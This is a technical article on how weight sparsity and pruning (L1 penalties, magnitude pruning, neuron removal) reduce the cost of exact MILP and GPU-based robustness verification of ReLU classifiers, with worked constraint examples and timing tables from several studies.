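# Weight sparsity and pruning as aids to neural network verification

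## What an exact verifier has to solve

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required for every input in a given region, not just the inputs it was tested on. Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves this or finds an input that violates the requirement. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and it can take many hours on a single image.

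Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero or deleting whole neurons. Engineers usually prune a network so that it runs faster and uses less memory. Pruning also shrinks the mathematical problem that a verifier has to solve, so a network that took far too long to verify can become practical to verify once most of its weights are zero.

The networks concerned consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the products and adds a learned bias to get its pre-activation. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron is active if its pre-activation is positive, and outputs that value. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. The last layer of a classifier has one output per class and no ReLU, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest output. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, fit the same description,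 since a convolution is a set of weighted sums in which most weights are zero and the others repeat.

### The robustness query

Most work on verification concerns one property, robustness to small changes of the input. Trained networks are prone to adversarial examples: inputs that look almost identical to an ordinary image but that the network puts in a different class. The robustness query asks whether any such input exists near a given image x whose correct class is c. Let ε, the perturbation radius, be the largest change allowed to any single input value, and let f_k(x′) be the network's output for class k on the input x′. The network is robust at x if

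f_c(x′) > f_k(x′) for every wrong class k and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i.

The allowed inputs form a box around x. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use a solver to search the box for a point at which some wrong class scores higher than c. Any such point is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists shows that the network is robust at x. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, minimise f_c − f_k over the same box, and a negative minimum means that an adversarial example exists.

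Testing cannot prove that a network is robust to changes of up to ε in each pixel. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could only go up or down by exactly ε, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to try, and the worst input might not be among them. Attack algorithms search more efficiently by following the network's gradient towards a misclassification, but a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust. On one MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1, a strong attack showed that the network failed on 4.11% of the test images. Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact verifier on the same network and found that it failed on 4.38% and was provably robust on the rest, so the attack had missed 27 vulnerable images out of 10,000.

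### Exact and incomplete verifiers

An incomplete verifier gives up exactness for speed. The set of outputs that the network can produce as x′ ranges over the box has a complicated shape, because every ReLU bends it. An incomplete verifier instead checks a larger, simpler shape that contains this set. If the larger shape contains no misclassification, neither does the true set, so the proof is valid. If the larger shape does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the misclassified output may lie outside the true set.

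How much this matters depends on the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared several incomplete methods with their exact verifier on small MNIST networks that had not been trained for those methods, and the largest radius the incomplete methods could prove was less than half the true one. Incomplete methods do much better on networks trained for them, but the benefit transfers poorly to other methods. Xiao and colleagues cite a case in which one group's certification method could prove fewer than 10% of inputs robust on a network trained for another group's method.

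In practice the difference between exact and incomplete verifiers is less clear, because users set a time limit and an exact verifier that runs out of time also returns no answer. More time helps an exact verifier but not an incomplete one, which has already done all it can.

### One neuron as a set of linear constraints

Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLUs. Without them, the robustness query could be solved as a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Solvers handle linear programs efficiently even with many thousands of variables. The ReLU's kink at zero rules out a plain linear program. One alternative is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which the constraints stay linear but some variables must be whole numbers.

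Take one neuron with pre-activation y and output h, and suppose that y stays between l and u for every input in the box, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues introduce a variable z that may only be 0 or 1 and write four constraints:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ y
- h ≤ u·z
- h ≤ y − l·(1 − z)

These rows reproduce the ReLU for both values of z. If z = 0, the third row becomes h ≤ 0, which together with the first forces h = 0. The second row then requires y ≤ 0, as it should for an inactive neuron, and the fourth reduces to y ≥ l, which already holds. If z = 1, the fourth row becomes h ≤ y, which together with the second forces h = y. The first row then requires y ≥ 0, and the third adds nothing because y never exceeds u. So z records whether the neuron is active, and l and u are constants just large enough to make a row redundant when it should not apply.

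*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) writes the same constraints in a different form. It splits the pre-activation into a positive part and a negative part, y = h − χ, with h, χ ≥ 0, h ≤ M·z and χ ≤ μ·(1 − z). Substituting χ = h − y, M = u and μ = −l gives the four rows above.

The full program for a network contains, for each neuron, such a block and an equation y = w·x′ + b that relates the neuron's pre-activation y to the previous layer's outputs x′. It also contains the constraints of the input box and the condition that a wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

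### Stable neurons

The binary variable z is needed because the neuron might be active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others. Such a neuron is called unstable. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive throughout the box and h is always 0. If l ≥ 0, it is active throughout the box and h always equals y. In both cases the neuron is stable and needs no z.

| Neuron over the box | Condition | Variables left | Rows left | Binary variables |
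|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | l < 0 < u | y, h, z | the equation for y and four inequalities | 1 |
| Stably active | l ≥ 0 | y | the equation for y | 0 |
| Stably inactive | u ≤ 0 | none | none | 0 |

A stably inactive neuron always outputs zero, so the program can omit both its output and its pre-activation. A stably active neuron contributes one linear equation, and its pre-activation y replaces its output h as the input to the next layer.

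Whether a neuron is stable in this sense depends on the box. The same neuron may be stable around one image and unstable around the next, and a larger ε makes instability more likely. Serra and colleagues instead look for neurons that are stable over the whole input domain.

A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. Take a neuron in the first hidden layer with four inputs, weights w = (0.6, −0.3, 0.05, −0.05) and bias b = −0.085. The image is x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and ε is 0.1. At x itself the pre-activation is

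0.30 − 0.12 + 0.025 − 0.025 − 0.085 = 0.095,

so the neuron is active. An adversary who wants to push it down lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.1. That changes the sum by 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.1, to −0.005. Pushing the other way gives 0.195. The range is [−0.005, 0.195], zero lies just inside it, and the neuron needs a binary variable. Its four rows are h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, h ≤ 0.195z and h ≤ y + 0.005(1 − z). The two smallest weights supply only 0.01 of the 0.1 by which the sum can move, but without that 0.01 the range would not reach zero.

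### Finding the bounds

The calculation above is interval arithmetic. Given lower and upper limits for every input of a neuron, the lowest possible pre-activation comes from pairing each positive weight with the lower limit of its input and each negative weight with the upper limit. The highest comes from the reverse pairing. For the first layer over a box, this simplifies to y(x) ± ε·Σ|wᵢ|, which is exact because each pixel can move independently.

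From the second layer on, interval arithmetic gives ranges that are too wide, because it ignores that a neuron's inputs depend on the same pixels. Xiao and colleagues give a small example. A single input x′ lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes x′ + 2, another computes 2 − x′, and a neuron in the next layer adds the two. The first lies in [2, 3] and the second in [1, 2], so interval arithmetic gives [3, 5] for the sum. But both neurons are always active and the x′ cancels, so the sum is always 4. If the last neuron also has a bias of −3.5, its true pre-activation is always 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 1.5]. The verifier would then use a binary variable for a neuron that does not need one. A loose range in one layer also widens the ranges in all later layers.

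A linear program gives tighter limits. For each neuron, the verifier maximises and then minimises y subject to the constraints of all the earlier layers, but lets every z take any value between 0 and 1. These constraints include the fact that the two neurons in the example share an input, so the linear program gives the right answer there. Each neuron requires two linear programs. Keeping z binary would give the best possible limits, but computing each limit would then mean solving a MILP, which can take exponential time. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid limit, though it may be loose.

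The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues applies the methods in order of increasing computation. It first computes the upper limit with interval arithmetic. If that limit is at or below zero, the neuron is stably inactive and the calculation stops. Otherwise, the verifier computes the lower limit, and if that is at or above zero, the neuron is stably active. It uses linear programs only if both tests fail. Stopping early is safe because a more precise limit would not change the constraints once the sign is settled.

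### Branch-and-bound

With all the limits in place the verifier hands the program to a MILP solver, and the solver's method is branch-and-bound. It begins by relaxing: every z may now take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the MILP into an ordinary linear program. For a single neuron, eliminating z from the relaxed rows leaves

h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and h ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

a triangle whose upper edge runs from the point where y = l and h = 0 to the point where y = h = u. The true ReLU runs along the two lower edges. For the example neuron the triangle is thin. At y = 0 the true output is 0 and the relaxed program allows at most 0.195 × 0.005 / 0.2 ≈ 0.005. A neuron with a range of the same width centred on zero, [−0.1, 0.1], would allow 0.05, about ten times as much. Both need one binary variable, but the second one distorts the relaxed program far more.

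If the relaxed program has no solution, the original has none either, and the network is robust at x. Otherwise, the solver picks a neuron whose z is fractional and creates two subproblems, one with z = 0 (the neuron is inactive) and one with z = 1 (the neuron is active). It repeats this process on each subproblem, and the subproblems, or nodes, form a tree. The proof is complete when every branch has ended in a program without a solution. If some branch yields an actual input that the network misclassifies, the search stops with that input as a counterexample.

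With k binary variables, the tree can have up to 2ᵏ leaves. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete, so no method is likely to avoid exponential growth in every case. But k counts only the unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues remark that a network with 1,000 ReLUs of which 100 need branching will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it. The tree also rarely grows to its full size. On the MNIST network mentioned above, more than 95% of the images needed no branching, while the hardest needed 1,387 nodes.

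Besides saving binary variables, tight limits reduce the relaxed program's error and the number of nodes the solver explores. Some earlier verifiers replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. This encoding is still correct, but for the example neuron it raises the relaxed program's error at y = 0 from about 0.005 to 0.0975. When Tjeng and colleagues switched their verifier to this symmetric version, the mean number of nodes per image rose from about 2 to 1,279. A second experiment kept separate limits but computed them over all valid images instead of over the box around x, and the mean rose to about 650.

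Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, try to improve on the triangle relaxation. Relaxing one neuron at a time limits precision, whatever slopes are chosen. Constraints that tie several neurons together are tighter but take a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a few neurons, which they choose with the same rules that other verifiers use to pick where to branch. On fully connected MNIST networks, this let their verifier, Marabou, solve 49% more queries.

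### Time, accuracy and what pruning can reduce

Verifying one image takes build time and solve time. Build time covers computing the limits l and u for every neuron and setting up the MILP, and solve time is how long the solver then takes. Computing the limits with linear programs lengthens the build but usually shortens the solve. Both can be long, so reporting only solve time can hide a slow build.

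The usual measure for a test set is provable accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within the time limit. It can never exceed the true robust accuracy, and it can be much lower if many queries time out. For one adversarially trained MNIST network, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, Tjeng and colleagues proved robustness for 92.79% of images and found misclassifications or counterexamples for 4.21%, leaving 3% undecided. Provable accuracy can therefore rise because the network has become more robust or only because the verifier has become faster on it, and pruning can cause either.

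Xiao and colleagues, who used the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, report that build time appeared to depend on the method for computing the limits and on the number of variables in the program. They say this number depends on how many weights are zero. Solve time appeared to depend on the number of binary variables and the total number of variables. Some of their queries took long despite having few binary variables, and they did not determine why.

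Pruning can act on the size of this program through three quantities:

- **Nonzero weights.** Each one is an entry in some equation y = w·x′ + b. Zeroing a weight removes the entry. If all the weights leaving a neuron are zero, nothing depends on its output and the neuron itself can go.
- **Neurons.** Each one brings up to three variables and five rows.
- **Binary variables.** Each unstable neuron brings one. Removing an unstable neuron removes it, and so does changing the weights so that the range of y no longer contains zero.

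Zeroing weights also affects whether neurons are stable. The width of a first-layer neuron's range is 2ε·Σ|wᵢ|, so zeroing a weight narrows the range as well as shortening the equation. But it also shifts the centre of the range, and a shift towards zero can make a stable neuron unstable.

### Verifiers in use in 2025 and 2026

The MILP approach was the fastest exact method around 2018. The strongest verifiers now run branch-and-bound on graphics processors (GPUs), mostly without a general solver. The change is visible in the yearly competition VNN-COMP, which runs every tool on cloud machines of equal cost and gives 10 points for a correct answer and minus 150 for a wrong one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed by several American universities with RWTH Aachen,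 won and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second. Both ran on a GPU. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Its developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time.

A GPU verifier obtains its bounds by linear bound propagation. For each neuron it computes a linear function of the input, A·x′ + c, that lies below the neuron's value everywhere in the box, and another that lies above it. The lowest value of the first function over the box is A·x − ε·Σ|Aᵢ| + c, the same formula that gave −0.005 for the example neuron. These computations are matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast, and the verifier can process a large batch of subproblems at once. Splitting a neuron adds a constraint with its own multiplier, and gradient ascent on these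 multipliers and on the slopes of the relaxation tightens the bound. A MILP solver solves a linear program at every node, so its bounds can be tighter, but it computes far fewer of them in the same time.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPU routine with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on one step, the tightening of neurons' bounds after a split. The GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds per round. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, even though it was cut off after ten iterations, and the errors in the bounds were similar. The comparison was run by the GPU routine's developers and doesn't cover whole queries, but the routine was more than 800 times faster, so it would still be ahead even if the measurements were off by a good deal. GPU verifiers also compromise, because recomputing the bounds of every layer after each split takes so much computation. Existing implementations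 mostly compute these bounds once at the start and afterwards improve only the bound on the final output.

α,β-CROWN still passes smaller networks to a MILP solver, after tightening the limits l and u with its own bound propagation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes an entrant named Bright, a GPU branch-and-bound verifier that can pass individual subproblems to a MILP solver under certain conditions. The tools have also moved beyond research groups. MATLAB has had an interface to α,β-CROWN since its 2026a release, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* applies it to networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision.

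Pruning affects the two designs differently. Unstable neurons slow both, because both branch on them. But a linear programming solver stores and processes only the nonzero entries, while a GPU multiplying ordinary dense matrices takes as long on a zero as on any other number. Scattered zeros should therefore help a GPU verifier mainly where they narrow the ranges enough to make neurons stable, whereas deleting a whole neuron makes the matrices smaller.

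## How solve time depends on the size of the program

In practice, the number of unstable neurons only partly determines how long a query takes, even though in the worst case each binary variable doubles the size of the search tree. Xiao and colleagues made four versions of one image classifier, adding another technique each time, and timed the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on each version. One step made verification several times faster without reducing the number of unstable neurons, while another removed nearly half of them but made verification less than twice as fast.

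### Four versions of one classifier

The classifier reads MNIST digits and has 4,804 ReLU neurons, in two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100. The perturbation radius is 0.1, and the solver is Gurobi 7.5.2 on eight processor cores. All four versions had adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm perturbs the training images and the network learns to classify the perturbed ones. The three added measures were:

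- an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero during training
- small-weight pruning, which sets weights smaller than 0.001 in absolute value to zero
- ReLU pruning, which replaces a neuron's ReLU with zero or with the identity if the neuron is nearly always inactive or nearly always active on the training images.

| Network | Unstable neurons | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Provable accuracy | Undecided images |
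|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 1517.9 | 650.93 | 2970.43 | 19.00% | 77.0% |
| + L1 penalty | 505.3 | 79.13 | 21.99 | 82.17% | 13.8% |
| + small-weight pruning | 502.7 | 19.30 | 11.71 | 89.13% | 5.8% |
| + ReLU pruning | 278.2 | 9.61 | 6.43 | 91.58% | 2.9% |

The counts and times are averages per image. Undecided images are those on which the verifier reached its time limit. Ordinary test accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.17% to 98.94%.

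Adding the L1 penalty cut the number of unstable neurons to a third and the solve time by a factor of 135. This result does not isolate a single cause, because the penalty shrinks all the weights at once. That leaves many of them at or near zero and also narrows the ranges of the pre-activations, which makes more neurons stable.

The factor of 135 is also unreliable. Verifying the network trained only with adversarial training was so slow that Xiao and colleagues ran just the first 100 test images, with a limit of 3,600 seconds each. They ran the other versions on all 10,000 images, with a limit of 120 seconds each. An image that times out is counted at the limit, so every average in the table is too low by an unknown amount. If each of the 13.8% of images that timed out with the L1 penalty added had needed a full hour, the average for that version would be about 500 seconds instead of 22,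 and the gain would be sixfold.

With equal time limits, the speedup is between 6 and 135 times. Six is probably too low, because Tjeng and colleagues left only 3% of images undecided, with 1,200 seconds for each, on an adversarially trained network that had the same architecture and also used an L1 penalty. The rise in provable accuracy from 19% to 82% is safer evidence than the ratio of times, since the version with the L1 penalty had only a thirtieth of the time per image. The 19% comes from a sample of 100 images, so its error is about 4 percentage points, which is small compared with the rise.

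Of the three steps, small-weight pruning gives the cleanest comparison because it barely changed the number of unstable neurons, and so the number of binary variables. Solve time still fell by a factor of 1.9 and build time by a factor of 4.1, so the gain must have come mostly from the equations having fewer entries.

The number of unstable neurons barely changed because such small weights hardly affect a neuron's range. A first-layer neuron in this network has 16 weights, and the pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Even if all 16 weights were below the threshold, zeroing them would move each end of the range by at most 0.016.

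The time saved per image was about 60 seconds of build time and 10 seconds of solve time. Much of the build time goes into the linear programs that tighten the neurons' bounds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports timings for linear programs of this kind on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The average time per neuron rose as networks became wider or deeper, and on the CIFAR-10 networks it also rose from layer to layer.

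Zeros make each of these programs easier to solve. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) explain that a linear programming solver repeatedly factorises a matrix built from the constraints, and that its routines can skip scattered zeros. Zeroing one weight in a convolutional network removes many nonzero entries from the constraints, because the weight is reused at every position of the image. In the second layer of this classifier, each weight appears in up to 49 equations.

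Tjeng and colleagues suggest another reason. Tiny weights next to ordinary ones give the program coefficients of very different sizes, which can cause numerical problems in the solver. Xiao and colleagues' experiment cannot separate this effect from that of having fewer entries.

The drop in solve time came mainly from the hard images, as timeouts fell from 13.8% to 5.8%. Each timeout counts as 120 seconds, and subtracting them shows that the mean solve time on the images the verifier did decide fell only from about 6.3 to 5.0 seconds. The images that timed out would have taken longer than 120 seconds, so the true speedup may well be larger than 1.9 times.

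ReLU pruning removed 45% of the unstable neurons. This eliminated about 224 binary variables, which shrinks the largest possible search tree by a factor of 2²²⁴, or roughly 10⁶⁷. Solve time fell by a factor of 1.8 and build time by a factor of 2.

The gain is modest partly because the solver rarely explores more than a tiny part of the tree. On the similar network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, more than half of the images needed no branching, 90% needed at most 201 nodes, and the hardest needed 50,360. When an image needs no branching, fewer binary variables can only make the linear program slightly smaller. The choice of neurons probably also limits the gain. ReLU pruning picks neurons that stay on one side of zero for more than 90% of the training images. When such a neuron is unstable around a test image, its range may extend only a little past zero, in which case its relaxation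 is a thin triangle and branching on it would help little.

Each row of the table describes one network, and solve times can vary a lot between training runs. *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks for Constraints Learning* (Cacciola, Frangioni and Lodi, 2023) reports that Gurobi took 8, 15 and 21 seconds to solve a verification problem on three networks trained with the same small architecture and settings. Given that variation, the difference between a factor of 1.8 and one of 1.9 means little. The measures were also applied in a fixed order, so the experiment does not show what ReLU pruning would achieve on a network without the L1 penalty.

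### Where the same measures were not enough

On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, a network with all these measures still had 665.9 unstable neurons per image. The verifier proved only 7.09% of the images robust and reached its 120-second time limit on another 26%. The average solve time was 83 seconds.

Besides being slow to verify, the network classified only 50.69% of the unperturbed images correctly, and at most a third of all images could have been robust. At the smaller radius of 2/255, a network with the same architecture and measures had 360.0 unstable neurons, and the verifier proved 45.53% of the images robust. Xiao and colleagues also added a training penalty on unstable neurons. On MNIST, it cut the number of unstable neurons from 278.2 to 101.0 and the solve time to 0.49 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised provable accuracy to 20.27% but lowered ordinary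 accuracy by ten percentage points.

### What predicts the time

Tjeng and colleagues compared networks of very different sizes to look for predictors of verification time. The table gives their averages for five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. All five had robust training, either adversarial or certified. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case error.

| Network | ReLU neurons | Unstable neurons | Classes ruled out | Build plus solve time (s) |
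|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121.18 | 6.57 | 3.52 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 545.90 | 3.14 | 135.74 |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 311.96 | 6.87 | 46.33 |
| Two hidden layers of 200, adversarial training | 400 | 55.21 | 4.77 | 3.69 |
| One hidden layer of 500, certified training | 500 | 297.66 | 0.00 | 312.43 |

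The total number of neurons is a poor predictor of solve time. The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but the verifier took almost forty times as long on one as on the other. The number of unstable neurons is a better predictor, and Tjeng and colleagues found that time also depends on how many classes the verifier can rule out in advance. It rules out a class if that class's highest possible output is below the lowest possible output of some other class. Each remaining class needs its own binary variable, because the program has to pick the largest of the remaining outputs.

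This second predictor helps to explain the last row. The network with 500 neurons and the large convolutional network have about 300 unstable neurons each, but the verifier took nearly seven times as long on the one with 500 and hit its 1,200-second limit on 16% of the images. It could not rule out any class for that network. A few extra binary variables matter little beside 300, so the number of classes ruled out probably reflects how far the computed ranges of the outputs overlap. If they overlap widely, the relaxed program leaves a lot of room for a wrong class to win, and the solver has to branch to close the gap.

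These times include the build as well as the search, and the build can take up most of the total. On the small network with certified training, the build took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds. Part of the large convolutional network's 46 seconds must therefore have gone to computing limits for 48,064 neurons.

The limits l and u also affect solve time. When Tjeng and colleagues computed them over all valid images, the mean solve time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds, and the number of nodes also rose. Looser limits leave more neurons unstable and widen the triangle of each unstable neuron, and this test does not separate the two effects.

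Xiao and colleagues' results at larger radii suggest that solve time depends on the width of the triangles as well as their number. With all the measures in the first table, their MNIST networks for ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 had 278.2, 198.3 and 160.9 unstable neurons, but the solve times rose from 6.43 to 9.41 and 11.80 seconds. A larger radius widens the ranges and brings more images close to the point where the network fails, where a proof needs tighter bounds. Either effect could outweigh a smaller count. A count of unstable neurons is therefore most useful for comparing versions of the same network at the same radius.

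### Pruning and the width of the ranges

Since narrower ranges help the solver, it matters what zeroing weights does to them. Lastruccio and colleagues proved a simple result for interval arithmetic. Write Δy for the width of a neuron's pre-activation range and Δh for the width of its output range. Then

Δyᵢ = Σₖ |wᵢₖ| · Δhₖ,

where the sum runs over the neurons k of the previous layer. Setting a weight to zero removes a term that cannot be negative, so Δyᵢ cannot grow. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so Δhᵢ cannot grow either, and the argument repeats in the next layer. Zeroing any set of weights, with the rest fixed, therefore leaves every range in the network as wide as before or narrower.

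The effect of pruning on neuron ranges compounds with depth. In a network whose neurons all stay active, cutting each layer's weighted sum by 10% leaves the ranges after six layers at 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of their original width. Consistent with this, Lastruccio and colleagues found the largest gains in deep, narrow networks.

The result covers only the width of a range, but removing a weight can also shift the range and make a stable neuron unstable. For example, a neuron whose pre-activation runs from 0.02 to 0.30 is always active. If one of its weights is 0.2, on an input between 0.8 and 1.0, that weight contributes between 0.16 and 0.20, and removing it changes the range to [−0.14, 0.10]. The new range is narrower, 0.24 instead of 0.28, but it contains zero, so the neuron now needs a binary variable. The result also doesn't cover retraining, which engineers usually do after pruning and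 which can enlarge the remaining weights and widen the ranges again. In the experiments of Lastruccio and colleagues, the ranges stayed narrower even after retraining.

### Optimising over pruned networks

Engineers also put networks into MILPs to solve optimization problems. They train a network, called a surrogate, to approximate a slow simulation or an unknown relationship, then use a solver to find the input that gives the best output, such as the best operating point of a chemical plant. The surrogate's ReLUs become the same constraints as in a robustness query, so solve times from this field are also relevant to verification.

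Cacciola and colleagues used the search for an adversarial example as their test problem. They trained fully connected MNIST networks with a penalty that drives all the weights of a neuron to zero together, removed the neurons whose weights had become negligible, and retrained the rest briefly. They limited Gurobi to 1,800 seconds per problem. Each row below gives the range over three training runs for a problem that had no adversarial example on any unpruned network for which Gurobi could solve it.

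| Hidden layers | Neurons before | Neurons after | Time before (s) | Time after (s) | Nodes before | Nodes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 100 | 72–82 | 8–21 | 2–4 | 5,820–12,040 | 3,328–6,482 |
| 2 × 100 | 200 | 141–149 | 35–39 | 16–18 | 2,971–3,112 | 2,951–3,107 |
| 2 × 200 | 400 | 199–201 | 782 to over 1,800 | 19–28 | 58,656–424,758 | 2,997–3,600 |
| 6 × 100 | 600 | 302–357 | 475 to over 1,800 | 44–231 | 14,334–798,306 | 3,173–11,417 |

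Cacciola and colleagues argue that removing neurons speeds up the solver exponentially. The table supports this only in part. With two layers of 100, removing more than a quarter of the neurons halved the time but did not change the number of search nodes, so the whole gain came from less work per node or in preprocessing. With two layers of 200, pruning cut the number of search nodes from at least 58,656 to about 3,000 and the time by a factor of at least 28. The pruned versions of this network had about 200 neurons left, the same number as the unpruned network with two layers of 100, and Gurobi solved them slightly faster. Solve time depends on the size of the network given to the solver, so pruning can save more time on a network that starts larger.

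In a larger study, Lastruccio and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained more than 1,000 ReLU networks of different depths and widths as surrogates for a mathematical test function and for a chemical process. They pruned single weights, pruned whole neurons, or used the same penalty as Cacciola and colleagues, then solved the resulting programs with Gurobi and with HiGHS, an open-source solver. Pruning made the solver between ten and ten thousand times faster, and the gain grew with the complexity of the unpruned network. They attribute the speedup to fewer variables and constraints, fewer binary variables and tighter limits l and u. They solved optimisation problems on surrogate networks rather than proving the robustness of image classifiers, so speedups of this size may not carry over to robustness queries.

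Compression that does not change the structure of the program does not help in this way. Quantisation, a popular way to make networks run faster, stores each weight with fewer bits. In the MILP a weight is only a coefficient, and Cacciola and colleagues expect rounding it to make at most a minor difference to the solver.

### Scattered zeros or whole neurons

Cacciola and colleagues prefer removing whole neurons to zeroing scattered weights, partly because it deletes variables and constraints, not just individual coefficients. Their other reason is specific to Gurobi, which since version 10.0.1 can recognise a block of constraints as a neural network and tighten its bounds automatically. They think scattered zeros would very probably stop Gurobi from recognising the network, but their experiments include no network with scattered zeros to test this.

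Later results do not support a general preference. Lastruccio and colleagues compared the methods by accuracy after pruning and solver time. Pruning single weights and the penalty that removes neurons gave most of the best combinations, while simply removing the neurons with the smallest weights gave few. The distinction between pruning weights and pruning neurons also blurs at high sparsity, because a neuron that has lost all its incoming or outgoing weights can also be removed.

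Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, tested both kinds of pruning with Gurobi 10.0.1, the version that recognises networks. To find adversarial examples for a dense (unpruned) network, they pruned it, ran Gurobi on the pruned copy instead of solving the dense network's MILP, and checked each candidate on the dense network. Any candidate that fools the dense network is a real counterexample, but if the search finds none, this doesn't prove that the dense network has none.

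The experiments covered 160 problems on small classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), with a limit of 300 seconds. The table shows how often searching the pruned copy, without retraining, was faster than solving the dense problem.

| Share removed | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
| Whole neurons | 75.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |

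Removing neurons did slightly better than removing weights at low rates and clearly worse at high ones, and it led to more timeouts at every rate. But removing a given share of the neurons removes a larger share of the weights. Lastruccio and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons and one output, which has 40 weights. Removing 20% of the weights leaves 32, but removing 20% of the neurons in each hidden layer leaves 28. The gap is larger in wider networks, so removing half the neurons leaves a much sparser network than removing half the weights.

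The percentages also depend on how fast Gurobi searches the copy and how well the copy's weaknesses match those of the dense network. They fall at 95% because the copy, though quick to search, had drifted too far from the original. The copy did not have to classify well. Without retraining, some copies had accuracy close to random guessing, but their adversarial examples still worked on the dense network. Retraining the copy raised the success rate at high rates of weight pruning, to 96.3% at a rate of 90%, but Pham and colleagues found that solving the dense problem directly was generally faster once they counted retraining time.

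### Scattered zeros on a GPU

All these timings come from solvers based on linear programming. None of the studies timed a GPU verifier on the same network before and after weight pruning, so we have to infer pruning's effect on GPU solve times from how these verifiers compute.

The time a dense matrix multiplication takes depends on the sizes of the layers and the number of neurons whose bounds the verifier has to compute, since each of these neurons adds a row to the matrices. Scattered zeros in the weights do not shorten it. Zhou and colleagues give an example with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Recomputing the bounds from scratch can take 10 seconds for a single subproblem, while evaluating the linear functions already computed over a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

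How much pruning helps a GPU verifier therefore depends on how it affects the unstable neurons. In the experiment of Xiao and colleagues, the L1 penalty cut the number of unstable neurons to a third, so its benefit should carry over well to a GPU verifier. Small-weight pruning made the MILP four times faster to build but did not change the unstable neurons, so it should barely help a GPU verifier.

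## Setting weights to zero: the L1 penalty and magnitude pruning

The L1 penalty, which brought the largest saving in the MNIST experiment of Xiao and colleagues, is a single extra term in the training objective. Let L(w) be the ordinary training loss, which is low when the network classifies the training images well, and let λ be a small positive number. Training then minimises

L(w) + λ·Σ|wᵢ|,

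where the sum runs over all the weights of the network. After training, a cut-off sets every weight that is still very small to exactly zero, and the network goes to the verifier.

### Why training leaves weights near zero

Training changes each weight in many small steps. Let g be the derivative of L with respect to one weight w, and let η be the learning rate, which scales the steps. One way to handle the penalty is to take the step for L alone, which gives v = w − ηg, and then to choose the new weight u that minimises

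(u − v)²/2 + ηλ|u|.

The first term keeps u close to v and the second charges for its size. For positive u the derivative is u − v + ηλ, which is zero at u = v − ηλ, and this solution is positive only if v is larger than ηλ. Negative u works the same way with the signs reversed. If v lies within ηλ of zero, neither case has a solution and the minimum is at u = 0. Together these give the shrinkage step

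u = sign(v)·max(|v| − ηλ, 0).

With ηλ = 0.001, for example, soft-thresholding turns 0.05 into 0.049 and −0.0004 into exactly 0. A weight that has reached zero stays there as long as |g| ≤ λ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. So a weight stays in the network only if moving it away from zero lowers the loss by more than λ per unit. A penalty on the squares of the weights shrinks them without making them exactly zero, because its pull weakens as a weight gets smaller.

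Ordinary training software doesn't use the shrinkage step. It treats the penalty like any other part of the loss and adds its derivative, λ·sign(w), to the gradient:

w ← w − ηg − ηλ·sign(w).

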